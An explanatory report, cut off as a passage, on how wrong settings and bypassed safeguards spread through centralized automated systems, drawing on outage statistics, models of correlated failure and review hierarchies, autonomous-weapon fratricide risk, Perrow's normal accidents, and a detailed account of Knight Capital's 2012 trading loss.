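# How misconfigurations and overrides spread through centralized automated systems: evidence from finance and military command

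## What centralized automated systems are and how they go wrong

In a centralized automated system, a single automated decision point, or a set of identical copies that draw on one source, determines what many units do. A decision point is the component whose output other components carry out without checking it again. The units can be trading programs, missile batteries, shop tills, servers or benefit claimants' files. Brokers, armed forces, welfare agencies and cloud companies build such systems because a machine that repeats one sound decision exactly is faster and cheaper than a thousand people making it separately, and usually more consistent.

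A centralized system spreads mistakes as widely as sound decisions. A clerk who mistypes a figure on a paper form spoils only that form, but the same error in a table used to update 10,000 files overnight makes all 10,000 wrong by morning. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 after a technician missed one server during an upgrade. Engineers call the share of units or actions that one error can affect its blast radius or, more plainly, its reach.

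### Three forms of centralization

In the simplest centralized automated system, one program makes every decision. At a brokerage, for example, an order router determines where to send each customer's order and in what size. Every order passes through the router, so a wrong setting affects them all. It also means that someone who knows the router is at fault can stop the problem by switching it off.

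A software update centralizes a system in another way. A vendor publishes one file, thousands of machines install it, and each then runs its own copy. Any fault in the file is in every copy, so the machines fail together, even though none commands another and the arrangement can look decentralized on a network diagram. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many units fail at once from a shared cause. Withdrawing the file does not fix the machines that have already installed it, and someone may have to repair them one at a time.

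In public administration, the shared element is often a rule, such as the formula a welfare agency uses to calculate a benefit for every claimant in the country. An error in the formula affects every office, even if offices use different computers or staff do the calculation by hand. The error doesn't crash any system, and it helps such errors last that claimants see only their own letters and have no easy way of knowing that other people's benefits are wrong too.

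These forms overlap. An organization treats an order router as a single decision maker, but the router usually runs as a set of copies on several servers that should hold identical code.

### Wrong settings and bypassed safeguards

A misconfiguration is a wrong setting, version, data source or operating mode in a system whose parts otherwise work as built. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a configuration fault more narrowly, as a wrong parameter setting, and notes that one can arise while maintainers change a running system. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024) sorts 772 cases from online platforms by root cause: a value that breaks a constraint, an unavailable resource, incompatible components, and a misunderstanding of what the setting means. A check for typing errors will not catch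 a misunderstood setting, because the person typed what they meant to type.

An expedient override is the bypassing, loosening or switching off of a safeguard to get past an immediate obstacle. The person acts on purpose but does not foresee the result. Avižienis and colleagues classify such acts separately, as deliberate but not malicious. They describe an operator who is trying to cope with an unforeseen situation, or who breaks a procedure without realizing what damage this could do. People often recognize the decision as a fault only after the system has failed. Nobody holds an inquiry when an operator was right to dismiss a warning, so the overrides on record are mostly the ones that went badly, which makes the subject harder to study.

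A software bug is different because developers build it into the code before the system goes into service. Sabotage is different because someone intends harm. Bad policy is harder to separate. If legislators set a benefit too low and the computer pays that amount, the system has worked, and any objection is to the legislators' decision. But if they set the benefit properly and an official enters it into the formula incorrectly, the system has failed, even though the program follows its written specification exactly. Avižienis and colleagues call this a specification fault, and concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable."

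Real cases rarely fit one category. A wrong setting usually does harm only because of a weakness already in the system, such as a missing range check. That weakness may itself be a bug or a deliberate shortcut by the designers. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, a report from the data-center body Uptime Institute, point out that an outage after a misconfigured update may result from a software defect, an incorrect change or a failed test. In their list of the worst outages of 2025, they classify a failure at Amazon Web Services as a networking and configuration error, but in the same row they describe a defect in the software that manages network addresses.

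### From slip to failure

The failures tend to follow the same sequence. An error enters the system and passes the checks, or someone bypasses them. Other components then carry out the error at machine speed. When someone notices, the response either stops it or makes it worse.

A misconfiguration often has no immediate effect. If no program reads a file before the end of the quarter, a wrong line in it does nothing until then, and by that time the person who wrote it may have moved to another job. Such an error is a latent fault (Avižienis and colleagues say "dormant") until some event activates it.

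Checks meant to catch an error include tests, a colleague's review and automatic limits. The person stopped by a hard limit cannot bypass it, while a soft limit is a warning that the person can dismiss. An error can also get through without any override if a valid value is in the wrong place.

An error that gets past the checks reaches components that do not check it again. As Avižienis and colleagues describe it, a fault first corrupts the internal state of one component. When the corruption reaches that component's output, the component has failed, but for the larger system this is still only an internal error. A spare component may absorb it, or newer data may overwrite it. Many errors end there, before anyone outside sees them. In a cascade, nothing absorbs the error, so the next component acts on the bad output and produces bad output of its own.

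How soon people notice a failure depends a good deal on how the system fails. An order router that keeps sending correctly formatted but wrong orders is harder to notice than one that stops working, and every minute it keeps running costs money. Monitoring software can also fail, either by missing a real problem or by raising a false alarm, and staff who have dealt with many false alarms are slower to believe a real one.

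Operators may be able to stop the error with a kill switch, a control that immediately halts a system's output whatever the cause of the fault. Some systems also have a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts activity when a rate, price or volume passes a threshold. Repairing the fault is riskier because it means changing a live system under pressure. Avižienis and colleagues treat all maintenance as a form of development, so it can introduce faults just as development can. Operators who misjudge the cause may even copy the fault to units that didn't have it.

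### How much harm, and to what

A rough relation ties these steps together:

harm = harm per unit per minute × units reached × minutes until stopped

Suppose a chain of 400 shops takes its prices from one computer, and a wrong discount costs each shop $5 a minute. If staff stop it after 30 minutes, the chain loses 5 × 400 × 30 = $60,000. If a manager makes the same mistake by hand in one shop and does not notice for a ten-hour day, the chain loses 5 × 1 × 600 = $3,000. If head office had tried the new prices in four shops first (a staged rollout), the same 30 minutes would have cost $600.

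Suppose instead that the error starts in only 50 shops. After ten minutes, head office wrongly decides that these 50 have the correct file and the others have an old one. It copies the file to all 400 shops and takes another 20 minutes to notice the mistake. At $5 per shop per minute, the loss is 5 × 50 × 10 plus 5 × 400 × 20, or $42,500. Leaving the 50 shops alone for the full 30 minutes would have cost $7,500.

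The relation is an aid to thinking, not a measurement. A trading loss per minute can grow as prices move against the firm, and reach grows during a cascade. For some harms, such as launching a missile at the wrong aircraft, even one unit and one minute are too much. But financial regulators weigh incidents in similar terms. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) covers 3,383 computer incidents that financial firms in the European Union reported as major. Most qualified because of how long they lasted or how many clients, counterparties or transactions they affected. Their reach varied widely. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none, while 30 incidents, about 1%, each affected more than a million transactions.

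A claim about a failure's reach also has to specify the system's boundary, because "system-wide" can mean a whole firm, a market, a fleet or a country. A failure that is total on one scale may be minor on the next. If a broker's router mishandles every order, the whole firm is affected, but only one of the exchange's participants is behaving oddly. The European figures include two large-scale events. On February 27, 2025, a storage fault disabled T2, the system through which banks in the euro area settle payments with one another, for about ten hours, and some salaries and pensions arrived late. On April 28, a blackout hit Spain and Portugal. The major banks' machines kept working because their data centers ran on generators throughout, but customers could not pay because shop terminals had run out of battery or lost their connection.

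Both events affect how the totals should be read, although neither began with a wrong setting. Each firm files its own report, so a single failure at a shared supplier can generate dozens of major incident reports, as the European Supervisory Authorities warn.

### How many outages begin with a change or a wrong setting

There is no single figure for automated systems in general. The counts come from cloud companies, data centers and banks, and they measure different things.

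Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of the company's internal reviews of outages between 2010 and 2017. New software releases triggered 37% of the outages and new configuration releases triggered 31%, together about two thirds. Hardware triggered 2%. Google classified root causes separately from triggers. Software was the most common root cause, at 41%, followed by failures in the development process, at 20%.

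Configuration errors seem to matter most in the most widespread outages. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) classified the outages that Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud reported for 2020. Configuration was the most common cause overall, and it led by a wide margin among outages that hit several regions. Within a single region, overload, failing machines and network trouble were also leading causes. This pattern would be expected if a bad setting can spread between regions but a broken machine cannot. The evidence is old and thin, since 122 events, about 46%, had no stated cause, and the study excluded Amazon because the company gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events.

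A more recent paper, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), attributes a smaller share of incidents, 24.5%, to configuration. Incorrect settings account for 13.1% of all incidents, for example when engineers provide far too few copies of a model during maintenance. Updates that conflict with other components or versions account for 6.4%, and missing or inflexible settings for 5.0%.

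Donnellan and colleagues report a survey of more than 450 data-center operators from February and March 2026. Those who had suffered a significant outage could name up to three common causes. Among 122 respondents with network outages, 41% named a failure of configuration or change management, down nine points from a year earlier but still the most common answer. Among 74 with system or software outages, 51% named such a failure, just behind the 53% who named faults in the software or firmware. Of 59 whose outside suppliers had failed, 54% named software or configuration error, which the survey does not separate. These are shares of respondents, so they are not comparable with the 24.5%. Results also depend on the question. When the institute asked 96 operators in 2025 for the primary cause of their data center's latest serious incident, power came first with 45%.

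The figures for expedient overrides are weaker still. In the 2026 survey, 59% of 199 respondents said staff failing to follow procedures was among the most common ways human error had contributed to outages. That answer covers both people who forgot a step and people who skipped it on purpose.

The European financial data, by far the largest recent set, have no category for configuration. Firms could report more than one cause per incident, and they attributed half of the incidents to system failure, 32% to external events, 19% to process failure and 12% to human error. A wrong setting could plausibly fall under three of these. Evidence from repairs is more suggestive. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) examines what engineers changed after incidents at Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, and finds that those changes were 4.6 times more likely than others to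 target server configuration. Configuration may have caused the incidents, or it may simply have been the best place to add protection against the next one.

Counts of outages also leave out the changes that went smoothly, so they cannot show how risky a single change is. For the same number of outages, Google's figure of two in three would mean a much higher risk per change at a company that changed its systems once a month than at one that changed them thousands of times a day.

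## Why a shared decision point turns small errors into large ones

A centralized system can fail less often than a decentralized one but do more damage each time it fails. We can calculate the size of this trade-off with simple algebra.

### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose each of N units, such as the shops in a chain, loses 1 with probability p in a given period and otherwise loses nothing. The expected total loss is Np whether or not the units fail together, because expected values add.

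The spread around that average does depend on how they fail. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which for one unit is p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of the N separate variances plus a covariance for every pair, a measure of how far two units tend to lose in the same periods. Counting each pair in both directions gives N(N − 1) covariances. If every pair has the same correlation r, each covariance is rp(1 − p), and so

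variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)rp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The units fail independently when r = 0. When r = 1, either all of them fail or none does, and the variance is N times as large. A shared decision point raises r towards 1. If each unit's chance of failing stays the same, the average loss does too, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) grows by a factor of up to √N, which is 10 for 100 units.

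Even a weak correlation matters when there are many units. With 100 units, p = 2% and r = 0.1, the standard deviation is 4.6 failures, against 1.4 for independent units. A correlation of 0.1 would arise, for example, if the shops took a common setting from head office in one period out of ten and decided for themselves in the other nine. All 100 would then fail together about once in 500 periods. Opening more shops would not reduce this risk, since the new ones would take the same setting.

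Centralizing usually changes p as well, because an organization can check one system more carefully than a hundred. Suppose it halves the failure rate:

| | 100 independent units | One central system serving 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given unit fails | 2% | 1% |
| Average loss per period | 2 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 9.95 |
| Periods with no loss | 13% | 99% |
| Periods in which every unit fails | practically none | 1% |

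The central system is twice as good on average. But ten or more of the independent units fail together in only about one period in 29,000, and the chance that all 100 fail at once is roughly 1 in 10^170.

Whether the central system is the better choice therefore depends on how much harm a total failure does beyond the loss of the 100 units. Let C be this extra harm, such as bankruptcy or customers having no working shop to use, measured in the same units. The central system's expected loss per period is 1% × (100 + C), or 1 + 0.01C. The expected loss for independent units is 2, since they practically never incur C. The central system is worse only if C exceeds 100, which means that losing all the units at once must be more than twice as bad as losing them one by one.

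In general, centralizing is worse when C > N(q/c − 1), where q is the failure rate of the independent units and c is that of the central system. If the two rates are equal, any added loss makes centralizing worse. If careful checking lowers the central rate to 0.1%, C has to exceed 1,900.

Past losses are a poor guide to this risk. Over 50 periods the independent units lose about 100 in total, while the central system has a 61% chance of losing nothing, so a manager who compares the two records will usually conclude that centralizing worked.

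### When one bad period damages the next

An added cost above 100 is plausible if a bad period weakens a system for the periods that follow. The economist Raaj Sah makes this argument about governments in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991). He compares a country's wealth to a fund split equally among investment managers, who stand for the people with authority over policy. He assumes that the managers are drawn at random from the same pool and act independently, and that the size of a manager's share doesn't affect performance. Mean future wealth is then the same however many managers there are, but wealth varies more when there are few. If each manager's yearly return has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, splitting the fund among 25 managers reduces the standard deviation of the fund's return to 4 points.

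Sah then adds a minimum level of capital. A country that falls below it may lose its credit rating, after which expensive borrowing and abandoned projects hold it back for years. A centralized country is more likely to fall below this level, so over time it does worse relative to others, even if centralized decisions bring considerable economies of scale.

Sah's historical evidence is less rigorous than his model. He observes that most developing countries had highly centralized governments in the four decades before he wrote, and that all but a handful, such as South Korea and Singapore, performed poorly. This pattern could reflect either a wide spread of results under centralization or a low average, and Sah does not claim that centralized and decentralized governments perform equally well on average.

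Letting one manager make all the appointments can have the same effect. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compare a pair of managers who each choose their own successor with a pair in which the senior manager chooses both. Managers are either competent or incompetent, and competent ones more often choose competent successors. When the senior manager makes both choices, the organization more often ends up with two competent managers, and also more often with two incompetent ones.

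The wider spread can also lower the average. If a second good manager adds less than the first, as Sah assumes, an organization gains less by going from one good manager to two than it loses by going from one to none.

### Identical machines

Unlike managers, copies of a program are all the same. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applies this point to weapons that would choose their own targets. He first considers how much harm a single weapon could do before an operator stopped it, comparing several that home in on enemy radars. The HARM, a missile that a crew fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy searches a wide area on its own for more than two and a half hours but can strike only once. A hypothetical drone with the same sensor could carry several missiles. If the sensor mistook friendly radars for hostile ones,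 the HARM would do the least damage and the drone would do the most, because it could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

Scharre argues that weapons of the same type are all open to common-mode failure because they run identical software, so conditions that make one weapon attack its own side could make the rest do the same. Soldiers also kill their own comrades by mistake, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make precisely the same mistake. He accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but he still warns of mass fratricide (fratricide is an attack on one's own or allied forces), because the rare failure could involve a whole fleet.

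When Scharre wrote, no country had announced plans to build fully autonomous weapons, so he had to reason from other machines. Patriot missile batteries had, however, already shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. His best example of a shared flaw is the first deployment of eight F-22 fighters to the Pacific. According to a retired general's remarks on television, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to it. The correlation between failures in the eight aircraft was practically 1.

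Scharre overstates the contrast between people and machines. Soldiers train from the same manuals and hear the same radio reports, and if a command post wrongly labels an aircraft as hostile, many of them will believe it. Their r is therefore above zero, though lower than that of identical machines.

### What a single well-checked system offers

A shared design also has advantages, the most important being that its owner can check it thoroughly. Scharre cites software industry averages of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to 0.1 to 0.5. Even at 0.1, the 20 million lines in an F-35 fighter would contain 2,000 errors. According to Scharre, NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's roughly 500,000 lines by assigning teams of engineers to the work. He considers this method unworkable for programs of millions of lines. It would also be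 impractical for an organization with a hundred separately written programs.

How well checking works also depends on how an organization arranges its reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz model this with projects that are either good or bad. A reviewer approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a smaller probability p₂, and can report only a yes or a no. In a hierarchy, two reviewers must approve a project in turn, so a good one gets through with probability p₁² and a bad one with probability p₂². In what they call a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve a project alone, and whatever one rejects goes to the other. A good project then gets through with probability p₁(2 − p₁) and a bad one with probability p₂(2 − p₂).

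Suppose the projects are software changes, and a reviewer passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad. The hierarchy lets through 81% of good changes and 4% of bad ones, while the polyarchy lets through 99% of good changes and 36% of bad ones. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz prove that a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy with reviewers of the same quality, however one defines good and bad.

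The two arrangements treat a project differently only when the reviewers disagree about it. The hierarchy is therefore better when such projects lose money on average, which happens when

(1 − a)x₂p₂(1 − p₂) > ax₁p₁(1 − p₁)

Here a is the share of projects that are good, x₁ is the gain from a good project, and x₂ is the loss from a bad one. If 95% of software changes are good, the hierarchy does better once the loss from a bad change is about 11 times the gain from a good one. A change that reaches every unit at once could easily cause a loss that large, so under this model, central approval works better for the changes that reach the most units.

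But this result depends on the second reviewer judging independently. If the two reviewers' errors on bad changes have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the second tends to trust the first, 12% of bad changes get through instead of 4%. With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed, and the figure returns to 20%. The same problem can arise when AI agents check one another's work, and researchers have begun to measure how errors multiply among them.

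An organization can also combine the two arrangements by setting up two separate pairs of reviewers and accepting a change that either pair approves. About 96% of good changes and 8% of bad ones then get through, which beats a single reviewer on both counts. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough layers of this kind could screen projects perfectly, but in practice the cost of reviewers limits how many layers an organization can add.

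A shared formula is also easier to correct. If a hundred offices use the same benefit formula, one correction fixes a fault in all of them, provided that the correction is right and reaches every office. If each office had written its own formula, finding a fault in one would reveal little about the other 99. Sharing a formula also means that two claimants with the same income and family receive the same amount. Errors made by independent offices might cancel out in the national accounts, but some families would still be underpaid.

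Sah and Stiglitz note that the case for hierarchy may be stronger when one unit's decision affects the value of another's. But they consider it misleading to argue that a hierarchy should never do worse than a polyarchy because it can always delegate. A superior with the right to intervene, they argue, also has a duty to do so when necessary, and must keep gathering the information to judge when that is. Delegation would make a hierarchy equivalent to a polyarchy only if the superior firmly committed not to intervene.

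Sah also has reservations about two common arguments for centralization, that it improves coordination and that it allows more careful selection of decision makers. Coordination requires communication, which introduces its own delays and errors. A centralized organization has good reason to select its few decision makers very carefully, but candidates learn to pass the selection test, and the test lags behind the abilities the job comes to require. A larger group is more likely to include someone with those abilities.

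### How a more accurate tool can lower the average

In the variance formula, a lower failure rate always means a lower average loss because each unit's loss is separate from the others'. This may not hold when the units compete for the same thing, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show with a model of hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Algorithmic monoculture is their term for many decision makers relying on one algorithm.

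Two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

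Suppose candidate A is the best, B the second best and C the worst, but the algorithm ranks them A, C, B. If both firms use it, they hire A and C. If the second firm had asked its own evaluator, it would have had another chance to notice that B is better than C. The shared ranking is more accurate than the evaluator's on average, but its errors affect both firms.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove their result under two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about first place, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the runner-up on that list. Second, the firm choosing second must do better when the firm ahead of it uses a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurate the evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt, whatever its rival does. Yet the firms would hire better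 people on average if both kept their evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow all the traffic on a network because every driver sensibly chooses it.

The harm in these examples is small. With three candidates whose values come from a uniform distribution and normally distributed ranking errors, the total value of the people hired can be about 4% lower with the algorithm than with human evaluators. In an example with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets a value of 0.551 from the algorithm and would have got 0.552 from its own evaluator.

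Sharing an algorithm does not always cause this harm. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, the firms do better by sharing it. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing itself has no effect, so firms should use the most accurate ranking available. In a case with 15 candidates and a different pattern of errors, the second firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

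This cost is separate from the danger of everyone failing at once. It arises even when the algorithm works as intended, and Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that this may make it hard to notice. Judging by the figures so far, it is a minor objection to a shared decision point, while the rare failure that hits everyone at once is a serious one.

### Central and local control at once

None of these models covers the time during a failure when somebody has to work out what is wrong and act. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems no division of authority makes this possible. His book *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999; first published in 1984) identifies two dangerous properties. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts can interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly affects others,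 leaving no slack for recovery.

Tightly coupled systems need central control because there is no time for discussion, and everyone has to carry out a prepared response immediately and exactly. But when a system is complex, the prepared response may not fit, so it needs local control by the people closest to the fault, who are the most likely to notice this and improvise. Perrow believed that no organization could provide both kinds of control at once, and he concluded that serious accidents are inevitable, or "normal," in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex.

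Scharre's main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. As he retells it, moisture from a leaking seal caused two cooling pumps to shut off. Within 13 seconds the reactor had shut itself down, a pressure-relief valve had stuck open and emergency cooling had started. The operators had about 2,000 alarms in the control room. A repair tag hid the indicator light for a valve in the emergency cooling system, so they took eight minutes to discover that the valve was closed. They took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that the relief valve was open, and some of the steps they took in the meantime were wrong.

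Other researchers answered that some organizations do combine the two kinds of control. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, and the team expected to find it run strictly by the rules. They were surprised to find that authority was flexible in daily work. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the duty to stop operations on seeing a danger, without first asking a superior. Because the operation is too complex for anyone to know every task, the navy divides the work among small groups that stay in constant contact.

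Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist, argued that people who have absorbed the same culture and training can make decisions on the spot that still fit together, so an organization can centralize its assumptions while leaving actions to individuals. But those assumptions are also a shared source of error, because if the training is wrong about something, everyone who received it will be wrong about it.

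*Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original carrier studies covered parts of organizations, such as flight operations, which do not necessarily represent the whole. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) go further and argue that carriers are not a counterexample to Perrow. The original researchers visited in peacetime, when a carrier could delay a landing or send an aircraft elsewhere, and they described the technology as stable and well understood. On this account, carriers are neither tightly coupled nor complex in Perrow's sense, so their safety supports his theory. The objection also limits what we can infer from the sailor's right to stop operations. Local authority to halt a system works well when halting is safe, which it would not be for a missile battery under attack.

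Dulac and colleagues nevertheless reject Perrow's pessimism. They agree with him that backup devices can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. But engineers can also make a system simpler or loosen the connections between its parts. Air traffic control is safe, they argue, because its designers deliberately did this. The designers divided the airspace into sectors with carefully limited handovers, and controllers keep enough distance between aircraft to leave time to correct mistakes.

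Designers couple parts tightly to get more speed or output from them, so loosening a system usually reduces one or the other. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, however, Perrow later described a textile industry of small firms around Philadelphia that was as large as New England's centralized one. New England's giant 19th-century mills were efficient and very profitable, but they were vulnerable to downturns, fires and floods.

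## Wrong settings in live trading systems: Knight Capital and two exchanges

Knight Capital, the firm that missed the server, accounted for about 10% of all trading in American listed shares in 2011 and 2012. The fullest account of the failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight accepted a penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

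### An unused program and a reused flag

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order, which Knight called the parent, into smaller child orders for exchanges and other trading venues.

The router still contained a program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg sent out child orders until a counter showed that they had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. They did not retest Power Peg, so they did not discover that it would no longer stop when the parent order was filled. The fault had no effect for seven years because nothing started the program.

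A flag, or yes-or-no marker, on an order could start Power Peg. In 2012 Knight was preparing for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, planned to open on August 1. Knight's programmers wrote new router code for these orders and reused the Power Peg flag to mark them. They intended to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that a "yes" would start the new code instead.

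Starting July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

This staged rollout was unlikely to expose the error, because the new scheme did not open until August 1 and the flag had no use before then. During those five days, a server with the old code would have behaved just like one with the new code. In an August 9 filing, quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), Knight blamed software installed "that day," which suggests that a few days' trial might have prevented the loss. The SEC's dates show that Knight did have a few days' trial, but it did not include use of the flag.

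### Forty-five minutes

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

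These positions were so expensive partly because Knight's own trades were moving prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

### The e-mails and the position monitor

Knight's systems had produced accurate evidence of the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, some customers' orders for pre-market trading caused an internal system to send e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled." A group of Knight staff had received 97 of these e-mails by the opening.

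Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to diagnose the problem afterward. The SEC concluded that including them in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. This is easier to see in hindsight, since the wording could have reassured a reader who didn't know that Power Peg was supposed to be gone. But Knight had almost an hour and a half before the opening to ask why a program it had abandoned nine years earlier was producing errors.

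Once trading began, senior staff did notice a very large position building up in the account that held trades the system could not match to an unfilled customer order. The account had a limit of $2 million. By the end, the position was more than 3,000 times that limit, assuming nearly all the unwanted shares passed through the account.

The $2 million limit had no effect because Knight had not connected it to the router. The firm's main monitoring tool showed positions only after trades were made, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. A hard limit linked to the router would have cut off the router's orders. Knight already had a similar control in one trading group, where certain strategies shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

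The holding account was also little help in finding the cause, because it collected positions from several sources and staff could not quickly tell where these particular positions came from.

Most of Knight's automatic checks examined orders before they reached the router, and at that point the 212 customer orders were valid. One check limited an order's price to within 9.5% of the best market price, but it did not cover orders like these, which arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. The trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a check on the size of individual orders would probably have found nothing odd either. To catch the error, Knight would have had to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and it had no control that did this.

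### The repair that spread the fault

Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a major incident. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders to the market. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code, the flag started Power Peg on those servers too.

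Undoing the latest change was a reasonable response to a sudden failure, since many outages begin with a change. The seven servers had also run the old code for years without trouble, but no orders for the new scheme were arriving then. After the rollback, the old code on those servers received these orders.

If the router divided the flagged orders evenly among its servers, the fault affected one in eight of those orders before the attempted repair and all of them afterwards. The SEC does not say when the repair was made or how much of the loss followed it, so the cost of that mistake is unknown.

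The problem is common enough that software engineers have standard precautions against it. In the Amazon Web Services (AWS) article *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, AWS engineer Sandeep Pokkunuri writes that the most common obstacle to restoring an earlier version is a change of protocol, meaning the conventions by which programs exchange data. For example, if a new version compresses the files it saves, the old version cannot read them, so going back is unsafe even if neither version has a bug.

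Pokkunuri recommends making such a change in two phases. In the first, engineers update every server to read the new format while the servers keep writing the old one. In the second, usually after a few days, the servers start writing the new format. Engineers can safely undo the second phase, but they cannot then undo the first, because some data is already in the new format. They must also confirm that every server completed the first phase before they start the second. Many installation tools report success once a minimum number of servers have taken the change, which would hide a single missed server.

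Knight's timetable resembled this method. It installed the new code from July 27, and the orders that needed it arrived on August 1, but nobody checked in between that all eight servers had the code. Knight's repair then removed the new code while flagged orders were still arriving. When Amazon's engineers go back to an earlier version, they change the programs that write the data before the ones that read it. Knight could have done the equivalent by no longer sending flagged orders to the router before changing the router's code. A new flag would also have avoided the trouble, because Power Peg would not have recognized it.

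Knight could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the router, without first diagnosing the fault. The losses averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, so even a few minutes of investigation was expensive. Disconnecting the router would have delayed or lost customer business, and might have embarrassed the firm if the alarm had proved false. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

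### What Knight had learned from an earlier loss

Ten months earlier, in October 2011, Knight staff ran a weekend test of the firm's disaster recovery arrangements. On Monday morning a trading desk mistakenly kept using the test data to generate automatic price quotes, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million.

Knight restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a disaster recovery checklist. Each change would make a repeat less likely or less costly, but all three applied to the quoting system, and none limited what the order router could do. According to the SEC, Knight only tried to prevent "the exact problem at hand from recurring" and did not consider more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause.

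A firm can't redesign everything after each mistake, and the missed server had little in common with the leftover test data. But Knight was reviewing its controls in 2011 anyway, because a new market access rule required brokers to have adequate ones. Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

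In its first case under the rule, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the firm had already lost.

### Tokyo, October 1, 2020

Other firms kept trading after Knight's failure. Mary Schapiro, then head of the SEC, said that circuit breakers on individual stocks and clear rules for canceling trades had helped limit the impact, in a statement quoted by the law firm CMS in *SEC* (2012). The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks but canceled trades in only six, as The Trade reported, so most of Knight's trades stood. Within a week Knight had issued $400 million of new shares, according to results published by Finextra, and the following July it merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

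An exchange is a decision point for all its brokers, and they cannot simply carry on without it. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's trading system, arrowhead, consists of several hundred servers. Many of their shared files were on two storage devices, each meant to take over if the other failed. Japan Exchange Group's *Investigation Report* (2020), written by a committee of the parent company's outside directors, explains why this arrangement failed. The committee relied largely on the company and the exchange for its account of events.

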